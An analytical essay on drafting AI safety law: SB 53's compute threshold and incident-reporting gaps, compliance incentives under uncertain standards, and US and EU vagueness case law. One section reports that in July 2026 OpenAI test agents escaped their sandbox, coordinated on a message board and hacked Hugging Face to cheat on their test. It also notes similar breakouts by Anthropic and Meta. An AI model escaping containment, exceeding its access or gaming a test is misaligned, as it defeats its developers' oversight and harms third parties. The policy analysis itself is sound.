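Suppose a detailed rule on testing AI models would cost $6 million more to write than a duty of reasonable care, because the state would have to commission research on which tests work. Suppose also that each release under the vaguer duty costs $200,000 more in legal advice and officials' time. The detailed rule would then recover its extra cost after 30 releases. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. If eight companies each released three covered models a year, that would take 15 months.

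The small number of companies is a weak reason for vague wording, because each company makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. A better reason is that a precise rule may not last the 15 months it needs to recover its cost. If a new training method makes the prescribed tests useless after a year, the rule has saved $4.8 million and cost $6 million, and the state has to pay for another one. A duty to report accidents within a fixed number of days lasts much longer, so precise wording is worth the cost there.

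Lawmakers also have reason to prefer standards when cases vary. Ninety days of required testing would be too long for a minor chatbot update and perhaps far too short for a system in which hundreds of AI agents work together. Lawmakers could set a different testing period for each kind of system. Kaplow points out that a law's level of detail is a separate question from whether lawmakers settle its content before or after people act, so a rule need not treat all systems alike. But setting the right periods requires knowing how much testing each kind of system needs, and often nobody knows this for the newest ones.

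Kaplow also stresses a benefit of rules that this calculation leaves out. People are more likely to do what a rule requires when they can easily find out what that is. Waiting for better information helps an official judge an accident afterward, but it doesn't help the engineers who were trying to prevent it. A developer that can look up its duty is more likely to meet it than one that must guess what an official will decide two years later.

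### The compute threshold

A precise rule can go out of date quickly, as SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations shows. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that. Some of those models set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's figure also seems to include everything the law would count. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to the initial training run (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that its figure does too.

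The law may still cover Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold. If even one does, Anthropic must publish a safety plan and follow it, because its revenue is far above $500 million.

Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, notes that developers must publish a report when they release a new or materially modified *frontier* model. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the compute threshold for a frontier model, so California can't demand a report on it under this provision, though Anthropic may publish one anyway. The definition of a reportable incident also refers to frontier models, so even a serious accident involving the smaller model might go unreported. A company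 whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no obligations, however capable those models were.

There is also no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, says the company has recommended since June 2026 that lawmakers lower the threshold to 10²⁵, the figure the EU uses. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

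A lower threshold would also become outdated. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years, and recent progress may well be faster. A fixed threshold will then miss new models that are as powerful as the old ones, while still covering older, less efficient models.

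The threshold's second weakness is that outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets it. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported analysts' estimates that a few models had crossed the line, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. After the law was signed, Brookings wrote that no current model met the threshold, which it put several orders of magnitude above current training runs. These claims contradict each other, and having a number in the statute didn't settle which was right, because companies usually keep their training figures secret. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's.

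Defenders of precise rules can reply that the problem is the specific threshold, which a legislature can change by amending one line. An outdated threshold misses some dangerous models, but which ones it misses doesn't depend on whether the governor likes the company that made them. An official who could cover any model that seemed "sufficiently capable" would miss fewer dangerous models, but could also choose targets freely.

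### The break-in that SB 53 did not reach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment for a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Most people would expect an AI safety law to cover an event like this.

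At a hearing of the state legislature on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also states that the law did not require OpenAI to report it. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and those did not trigger the law either, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

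The reason is the list of incidents that developers must report. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the list includes theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, but only if they result in death or bodily injury. It also includes harm on the law's catastrophic scale. The agents were plainly out of control, but they hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

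Only the remaining item on the list requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A determined official might have argued that it covered the July agents, because they had organised themselves without human involvement and "materially" can be read broadly. California's officials did not try this, at least in public, which is some evidence that officials don't always stretch vague wording when they could. The gap therefore remained, even though this item is the most open-ended on the list.

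McCandlish blames the compute threshold for the omission. The trade publication Forkast more convincingly blames the requirement of death, injury or catastrophic harm. A hack that injures nobody doesn't meet that requirement, whatever the size of the model, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ alone would not have made OpenAI report the hack.

Rules drafted in response to a particular accident tend to cover only accidents like it. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or under evaluation. It wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description closely matches the July attack, but it would not obviously cover an agent that copied itself to a rented server without breaking into anything, which is at least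 as worrying.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. SB 1047's looser duty of reasonable care would have let the state ask whether a careful developer would have isolated the agents better. But SB 1047 was also aimed at mass casualties and comparable harm, so the state might still have struggled to apply it to this break-in. California has since sued OpenAI anyway, alleging inadequate safeguards.

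The EU's experience suggests that loose wording helps only if officials read it broadly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the European duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and urges officials to interpret it in light of its purpose so that similar incidents don't go unreported. The case of the chicken coop on iron wheels involved the same disagreement. Reading the duty in light of its purpose would catch more of the accidents that matter, but a company that relied on the ordinary meaning of the words would have a fair complaint if the EU fined it.

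### Tests that companies can game

With precise rules, companies also know exactly what they must do to comply, and complying may be easier than being safe. Brookings reports a concern that companies will train models with just under 10²⁶ operations, or structure their businesses to keep revenue under $500 million. Reason warns that safety reports may become a formality, since large developers must send summaries of their risk assessments to the state every quarter, even when nothing has changed.

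An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic gives a more technical example. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace their work with shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is attractive for a rule because it is a single number that engineers already record.

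Kaplan objected that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can make a model much more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital points out that these comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and the models took the tests under different settings. Still, a company with a limit on its pretraining loss could do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could make its models riskier.

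Anthropic would instead judge the finished model by what it can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems it already does. It would also give independent evaluators access to companies' internal processes. This approach is harder to game than a single number but less predictable, because somebody has to decide how much a bad result on one measure should count against good results on the others.

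Companies can also game standards by courting the officials who apply them. They hire people who used to work at the agency, stay on good terms with the government and avoid public arguments with it. For a government that wants safe models, this is probably a smaller problem than companies training their models to pass a useless test, but it is a larger one for anyone worried about favouritism.

### How uncertainty changes a company's precautions

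Even if officials are completely fair, a company that doesn't know what the law requires may take the wrong amount of care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled the decision. In a slightly simplified form, a company chooses the precautions that give the lowest total of:

cost of precautions + (chance of being found liable × penalty)

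When a legal standard is uncertain, an extra precaution benefits a company in two ways. It reduces the harm the company might have to pay for, but the company discounts this benefit because it may never have to pay, which encourages too little care. The precaution also makes the company less likely to be found liable at all. This encourages too much care, because a company that avoids liability escapes the whole penalty and leaves others to bear the cost of any remaining accidents.

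Calfee and Craswell compare the two effects at the level of risk that is best for society, which they call x*. If L(x) is the expected harm at risk level x, F(x) is the chance of being found liable, and the dash means a rate of change, the company takes too little care when

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) > F′(x*) × L(x*)

and too much when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the extra harm from a little more risk, multiplied by the chance of getting away with it. The right side is the extra chance of liability from that same bit of risk, multiplied by the full amount the company would then pay.

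An invented example shows both results. Suppose each month of testing costs a company $10 million and reduces the expected harm to the public, steeply at first and then more slowly. Three months of testing is best for society because the combined cost of testing and expected harm is then lowest, at $70 million. A company that officials find liable must pay for the whole expected harm. The last three columns give the company's expected cost under three legal arrangements, with the chance of liability in brackets. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

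| Months of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Exact three-month rule | Uncertain standard | Erratic enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 85 | 95 (100%) | 95 (100%) | 27.0 (20%) |
| 2 | 20 | 55 | 75 (100%) | 58.5 (70%) | 29.9 (18%) |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 30 (0%) | 42 (30%) | 36.4 (16%) |
| 4 | 40 | 34 | 40 (0%) | 40 (0%) | 44.8 (14%) |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 50 (0%) | 50 (0%) | 53.6 (12%) |

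Under the exact rule, the company tests for three months. Under the uncertain standard, the official may require two months (a 30% chance), three months (40%) or four (30%). The official is right on average, but the company tests for four months. The fourth month costs $10 million and saves the company an expected $12 million by removing a 30% chance of paying $40 million. It reduces the expected harm to society by only $6 million.

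In the last column, liability hardly depends on testing. The company stops testing after one month because a second month would cost $10 million and reduce its expected penalty by only $7.1 million. This column also fairly describes what a company should expect from biased officials, although Calfee and Craswell did not write about them. If officials choose whom to punish mainly by whom they dislike, testing does little to protect a company from punishment, so the company has less reason to test. Besides being unfair to the company, selective enforcement can therefore make the public less safe.

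The size of the penalty matters as much as the wording. If a company that falls slightly short pays only for the extra harm caused by the shortfall, it has no incentive to take too much care, only an incentive to take too little. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Even if a month of testing spared a company a certain fine for one violation, it would save at most $1 million and cost $10 million, so fear of that fine will hardly make anyone too careful. In the EU, a company with $100 billion in turnover could face a $3 billion fine. Another $10 million month of testing would be worth the cost if it cut the chance of the maximum fine by a third of a percentage point.

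Companies dislike uncertainty even when it barely changes how they behave. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a company gets no reward for exceeding the legal requirement by a wide margin but pays more for missing it by a wide margin, especially if regulators concentrate on the worst violations. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), regulators might do that because such cases are easier to prove, may bring in more money or may offend the enforcers' own sense of justice. More uncertainty makes a large miss more likely, so big companies with good lawyers will often accept a stricter rule in exchange for a clear one.

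The best defense of loosely worded standards is that clear wording removes only part of the uncertainty. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them, and argues that the first matters less than people usually think because the others are everywhere. A law could state exactly which kinds of help with biological weapons an AI model must never give, and the developer still wouldn't know whether somebody will find a way to get that help out of its model next year. This is a good reason not to expect too much from precise drafting, but it doesn't excuse making the law less clear than it could be.

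### The case for narrow laws

Some critics of flexible rules think lawmakers should require less. Reason prefers SB 53 to SB 1047 because SB 53 relies on disclosure and incident reports and does not require government approval before a release or dictate technical methods. Companies can experiment while the state collects information, and lawmakers write stricter rules once a risk becomes evident. Reason calls this approach "narrow", which describes how much the law requires, not how exact its wording is. But the two often go together in practice, since a law with few duties gives a hostile official fewer possible breaches to look for.

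Competition is another reason to keep laws narrow. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the chief executive Darren Kimura argues that a large company can absorb such burdens but its competitors may not be able to. On this view, a company that asks for tougher rules may be seeking protection from smaller rivals. OpenAI could have both motives, and its proposal could be sensible even if it also benefits the company.

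The July break-in is the obvious problem for the narrow approach. Reason's plan depends on the state learning about risks as they appear, but the law did not require anyone to report the first big one. If OpenAI had kept quiet, California officials might have gone on believing that the law was working.

Supporters of narrow laws can argue that a narrow law that lawmakers repair every year may do better than a broad one whose meaning nobody knows. People noticed the gap quickly, and OpenAI proposed wording to close it within about a month. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's order in September revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Repairing the law afterward works for a hack that injures nobody, but it is much less reassuring for a risk that kills thousands of people the first time it occurs, which is the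 kind of risk SB 53 was written to prevent.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a government begin mostly with high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers put these into practice, and the government would urgently build up its own expertise. As it learned which practices work, it would turn principles into specific rules, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities with a named protocol.

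The pace would differ between requirements, and some could be precise from the start, which fits the calculation above. For example, a government already knows enough to set a reporting deadline, and companies will follow it many times before it goes out of date. The government knows much less about how to show that a new kind of agent is safe.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the proposal, and say that a government that doubts them might do better with more rules:

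- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

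The first four reasons look at least as plausible after the events of 2026 as they did in 2024. The fifth and sixth are harder to reconcile, because a regulator that knows too little to write a good test may also know too little to recognise a bad one, particularly when the company being judged supplied most of the evidence. Judging a test is probably still easier than writing one, and outside experts could supply some of the missing knowledge. The seventh is reasonable for a company with billions in revenue, but a smaller developer with one important model may not survive a long dispute about what "safe and secure" means.

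In practice, the later rules may never come. Officials who are used to deciding each case for themselves have little reason to give up that freedom, and a legislature that has passed one AI law may not want to reopen it. The proposal would be safer if it set a deadline for the regulator to publish specific rules or explain why it can't.

None of the seven assumptions is about whether regulators are impartial. Schuett and colleagues allow for developers whose interests differ from the public's, but officials' interests may differ too, for instance when a company has embarrassed the government. A government concerned about this could still start with principles on safety testing, where nobody knows enough to write good rules. It would have less reason to leave open which companies the law covers or when they must report an accident, because official discretion on those questions adds very little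 to safety.

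## When courts strike down a law as too vague

An American company that can't tell what a safety law requires can ask a court to strike the law down. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which courts derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process, a law is invalid if it is too unclear to give fair notice or to restrain arbitrary enforcement. The company doesn't have to prove that an official is biased against it, which helps because officials rarely admit bias. But judges are most tolerant of vague wording in civil laws that regulate business, and most AI safety laws are of this kind.

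### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The usual starting point is *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). The U.S. Supreme Court quoted its explanation of the doctrine ten years later in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates*. Laws must give people a "reasonable opportunity to know what is prohibited", because a vague law can trap the innocent. They must also provide "explicit standards for those who apply them", or police officers, judges and juries will make basic policy case by case. Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school, and the city charged him under an ordinance against noise that disturbed classes. He lost his vagueness challenge because the Court thought a jury could compare the disturbance with the school's normal activity.

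A law can meet the requirement to limit officials' discretion but fail the requirement to give fair notice, or the reverse. The classified threshold for federal review of AI models gives developers no notice, but it may leave the NSA director little discretion in applying it. Conversely, if a law made it an offence to disobey any instruction from an official, anyone who received an instruction would know what to do, but officials could give instructions to whomever they liked.

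In 1992, Chicago passed an ordinance against gang loitering, which it defined as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose". If an officer reasonably believed that a gang member was loitering with at least one other person, the officer had to order everyone there to leave. Anyone who disobeyed could go to prison for up to six months. Eleven trial judges held the ordinance invalid and two upheld it.

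In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), six U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down Chicago's loitering ordinance. The city argued that people had notice because an officer always warned them first. Three justices said the warning came too late, since officers gave it only after people had done what the ordinance counted as loitering. The majority objected mainly to the officers' discretion, because the ordinance's test of whether a person had an "apparent" purpose depended on who was watching. The police department's internal guidelines allowed only designated officers to make arrests, and only in areas the department kept secret, but the majority did not think these rules limited discretion enough. Justice Stephen Breyer added that it did not matter whether a particular officer had acted wisely, because "the policeman enjoys too much discretion in every case".

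The majority relied on *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), in which the Court had called arbitrary enforcement the more important of the two concerns. A California law required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification if an officer asked, but it did not define what would satisfy the officer. Police had stopped Edward Lawson about 15 times in under two years. The Court held that a legislature must set at least minimal guidelines for the people who enforce its laws.

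An AI developer could cite both cases to argue that a regulator's private promise to be sensible does not make a statute valid if the statute sets no limits. But Lawson and the Chicago defendants were individuals who faced arrest on the street, and courts expect more of a company with a legal department.

### Words about risk

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that, like many AI laws, relied on a phrase about risk. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for certain gun offenders with three earlier violent felonies. A crime counted as violent if it presented a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors said Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun qualified. Under the Court's own precedents, the judge had to ignore what Johnson had done with the shotgun, imagine the ordinary case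 of that offence, and decide whether that case was risky enough. Justice Antonin Scalia concluded that judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case or to decide how much risk was enough.

Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of statutes that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to real conduct. On this view, the phrase "unreasonable risk" alone would not make an AI law unconstitutionally vague, because judges can decide whether a company created such a risk by releasing a particular model after particular tests.

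The Court applied *Johnson* to immigration in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines with two burglary convictions, under a similarly worded definition of a violent crime. It argued that deportation was a civil matter, so the Court should accept more vagueness. The Court refused by five votes to four. In the main opinion, justices in the majority reasoned that deportation is too severe a penalty for a looser test.

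Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the fifth vote but wanted to go further. His separate opinion begins, "Vague laws invite arbitrary power." He saw no good reason to hold civil laws in general to a looser standard than criminal ones, since a civil case can end in a ruinous fine or the loss of a professional licence. He also argued that vague laws leave officials and judges to make hard decisions that the Constitution assigns to the legislature. No other justice joined his opinion, but if a majority adopted this view, AI companies would have a much better chance of overturning vague safety laws.

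### Why business laws get more leeway

In *Hoffman Estates*, a village near Chicago required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside sold pipes, cigarette papers and a mirror with the word "Cocaine" painted on it. When the owner asked which items the ordinance covered, the village attorney advised him to clear a section of the shop "for his protection", and he did. Flipside then sued instead of applying for a licence or asking the village for a formal interpretation.

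Flipside lost, and the U.S. Supreme Court used the case to explain what makes the vagueness test looser or stricter:

- **Economic regulation** gets a looser test. Its subject is often narrower, businesses can be expected to read the law before they act, and they may be able to ask an agency what it means.
- **Civil penalties** also loosen the test, because a misunderstanding costs less than a criminal conviction.
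- **A knowledge requirement** helps a law survive, since people who must know or intend what they are doing are less likely to break it by accident.
- **A threat to constitutional rights** such as free speech tightens the test. The Court called this "perhaps the most important factor".

Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls these categories "blunt". A $1 million fine and a $3 billion fine are both civil, for example. The Court did look past the label in Flipside's case. The ordinance nominally carried only civil penalties, but the village admitted that it was "quasi-criminal". The justices were therefore willing to apply a fairly strict test, though they still upheld the ordinance.

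Flipside also sold roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette. The village's guidelines expressly covered them. A business whose conduct a law plainly covers can't complain that the law is unclear as applied to others. On that principle, an AI developer that did no testing couldn't win by arguing that it's unclear whether three months of testing is enough. The Court added that a law that doesn't affect constitutional rights is void on its face only if it is vague in all its applications. In *Johnson* it moved away from that rule, and lower courts disagree about how far.

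The appeals court had worried that officials would use the ordinance against people with alternative lifestyles. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a "speculative danger of arbitrary enforcement" did not make the ordinance void before anyone had enforced it. A company that fears a hostile regulator and sues early therefore has no record of enforcement to show a judge, but if it waits for one, it may be the first company fined.

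A California judge took a similar approach to an AI law in March 2026. The statute, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asked the court to suspend the law, partly because it did not define "dataset" and "data point" and because its list of 12 required topics was not complete. Judge Jesus Bernal refused, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports. He thought the list made "high-level summary" clear enough for now, and observed that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. xAI had also asked whether the law covered systems licensed from other developers, but it had not shown that it had any.

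The ruling was preliminary, and Bernal allowed that better evidence could change the result. He also let the case continue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against xAI, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But xAI still doesn't know how detailed its summary must be. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the statute doesn't specify this and that California's Attorney General had issued no guidance.

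### What "reasonable" meant in four business cases

Four older cases about prices and competition show how much depends on what a company has to estimate. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to restrain trade, and in 1911 the Supreme Court read it to forbid only unreasonable restraints. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), executives in the turpentine trade argued that this was too vague for a criminal law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed. He wrote that a man's fate often depends on his "estimating rightly" some matter of degree, and that a person who misjudges how dangerous an act is may even be executed for it. (The Court reversed the convictions anyway, because of an error in the jury instructions.)

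A year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky*, Holmes wrote the opinion that struck down Kentucky's antitrust law. The state's courts had read the law to let companies combine as long as they did not move prices away from "real value", meaning the market value under fair competition and normal conditions. A maker of farm machinery therefore had to work out what its machines would have sold for in a market that did not exist, which Holmes thought demanded "gifts that mankind does not possess".

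In *Cline v. Frink Dairy* (1927), the Court also struck down Colorado's antitrust law, which excused companies that could not make a "reasonable profit" without combining. But in *United States v. National Dairy* (1963), it upheld a federal ban on selling at "unreasonably low prices" to destroy competition. Prosecutors accused National Dairy of selling milk below cost around Kansas City to drive out smaller dairies, and the Court held that the ban was clear enough as applied to below-cost sales made for that purpose.

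The two laws that survived gave defendants something to judge their conduct by. National Dairy could compare its prices with the costs in its own accounts, and it knew whether it was trying to ruin its competitors. The turpentine executives could consult a long history of court decisions on restraint of trade. International Harvester had nothing to consult, because no record exists of prices in an imaginary market. Scalia similarly objected in *Johnson* that judges had to imagine an ordinary crime. This difference explains the four rulings better than distrust of the states does. Both surviving laws were federal and both that fell were state laws, but in 1921 the Court had also struck down a federal ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities.

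The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because judges regularly ask what a reasonable person would have done, and that person is imaginary too. But judges can compare a driver with thousands of real drivers, while under the Kentucky law they had no real markets to use for comparison.

### Fair notice from agencies

Even when a statute is clear enough to survive, an agency can treat a company unfairly by announcing how it interprets the statute only after the company has acted. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court considered broadcasts with isolated swear words and one with about seven seconds of nudity. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not usually treated such brief moments as indecent. It changed its policy in 2004, applied the new policy to earlier broadcasts, and fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million. The Court set aside the FCC's decisions because the broadcasters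 had no warning when the programmes aired. It did not decide whether the new policy was too vague, and it left the FCC free to revise that policy.

The federal appeals court in Washington had given companies similar protection in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). General Electric used a solvent to rinse toxic chemicals out of old electrical transformers. It distilled the dirty solvent to reuse some of it, and burned the rest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its rules to require burning all the dirty solvent, and fined the company $25,000. The judges accepted the agency's reading but cancelled the fine, because a company acting in good faith could not have identified that requirement with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's public statements.

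Companies get less protection when an agency has to persuade a judge. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times and took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, alleging among other things that one hotel's system used "micros" as both the user name and the password. The agency relied on a law against "unfair" business practices that does not mention cybersecurity. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it which precautions to take.

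The appeals court ruled for the FTC. Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute might require, not of what the FTC thought it required, because a judge would be deciding for the first time what the statute meant. The statute's test is whether a practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Wyndham could have weighed the harm against the benefits itself, at least after the second break-in.

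The state AI laws resemble *Wyndham* more than *General Electric*, since an attorney general has to prove most violations in court. A developer accused of making an unreasonable statement about risk probably couldn't avoid liability just because the attorney general had never published guidance on what counts as reasonable. If New York's new AI office adopted a surprising reading of its own regulations and fined a company for past conduct, the company would have a stronger case.

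Courts demand more precision in an order against one company than in a general law. LabMD, a small medical testing laboratory, exposed information about 9,300 patients after an employee installed a file-sharing program on a work computer. The FTC ordered it to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the appeals court in Atlanta held that the order was unenforceable because it did not tell the company to do or stop doing anything specific. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would bring an expert on what was reasonable, and the judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them.

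A legislature could still impose a duty of reasonable care on AI developers, because the court did not hold that the underlying statute was too vague. But an official who catches a developer being careless should order it to take a specific step, such as disconnecting test agents from the internet, and not just to "maintain reasonable containment".

### Legal certainty in the European Union

EU courts apply a principle of legal certainty, which requires laws to be clear enough for people to foresee their consequences. It serves much the same purpose as fair notice. European judges also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU but influences its law, upheld a supermarket manager's conviction for selling medicines without a licence. The legal definition of a medicine was imprecise,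 but the court expected a professional to take advice.

The best guide to fines under the AI Act is probably *Degussa v Commission* (2006). A chemical company argued that the European Commission had too much freedom to set cartel fines of up to 10% of turnover. The EU court disagreed, because the law capped the fines, required the Commission to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and let judges review the result. The AI Act also caps fines and provides for court review, so a company would probably do better to challenge a particular fine than to attack the words "assess and mitigate" in general.

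### xAI's suit against Colorado

In April 2026, xAI brought a vagueness claim against Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205. The law, which concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have taken effect on June 30, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

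In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that the Act failed to define its main terms adequately and that this "invites arbitrary enforcement". The state's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, had exclusive power to enforce the Act and could also write the rules explaining it. The company said this left him free to use the law against political opponents, but it did not identify any he had targeted. Weiser had called the bill "really problematic".

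Some of xAI's complaints about the wording are better than others. The Act allowed companies to use AI to "redress historical discrimination", and xAI asked how far back history went and whether it included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. A developer would have trouble answering those questions from the text. xAI also objected that an AI system counted as a "substantial factor" in a decision if anyone used its output as a basis for that decision, which could cover almost every use. That complaint is mainly about breadth, not vagueness.

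The attack on "reasonable care" is the weakest in xAI's complaint, which does little more than call the term "undefined and uncertain", although courts have applied it in negligence cases for centuries. xAI's objection to Weiser's rulemaking power could also work against xAI, because under *Hoffman Estates* the chance to get an official clarification counts in a law's favour.

The Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's suit on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* describes this as the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. The department's complaint made two equal protection claims, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarises, and did not argue that the law was vague. Clearer drafting would not answer these claims, which were that the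 Act pushed companies to discriminate by making them correct statistical disparities between groups, and that its exception for increasing diversity authorised discrimination.

The suit stopped enforcement without a ruling on any of these arguments. Weiser agreed to a pause, and on April 27 a magistrate judge ordered him not to start an investigation or enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement law passed in that legislative session.

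Colorado passed a replacement law within weeks. LawFuel reports votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14. The new law drops the focus on high-risk AI and concentrates on notice to consumers, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. For three years, it says, the Attorney General must give companies 60 days to fix an alleged violation before taking action. This helps a company that misunderstood the law, but the Attorney General can still choose which companies receive a notice.

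Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on draft rules for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the court docket showed no such request by mid-November. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC says the replacement law may have made some or all of the claims moot. McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

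### Which AI safety provisions would survive

Suppose one law imposes a duty on developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties, and an attorney general can sue violators for a civil fine. Suppose another gives a cabinet secretary the power to forbid the release of any model that the secretary finds to pose an "unacceptable risk", and a company that releases a forbidden model pays a civil fine.

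| *Hoffman Estates* factor | Duty of "reasonable care" | Power over "unacceptable risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Economic regulation | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty | Civil fine | Civil fine, but a ban could cost a company its main product |
| Knowledge requirement | No, though the danger must be foreseeable | Yes in practice, since the company knows about the ban |
| Threat to speech | Small, because the duty mainly concerns testing and safeguards | Larger, because an official can stop the public from using a system that produces text |

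The duty would very probably survive a vagueness challenge. It applies to what a company actually did, a judge decides whether the company broke it, and negligence law supplies a method for deciding. The best precedent against it is the Montana speeding case, in which the court found "reasonable and proper" too vague. But that was a single state court ruling by a one-vote margin, and it concerned a driver whom a patrol officer could ticket on the spot. An AI developer has months to plan a release and can pay for advice.

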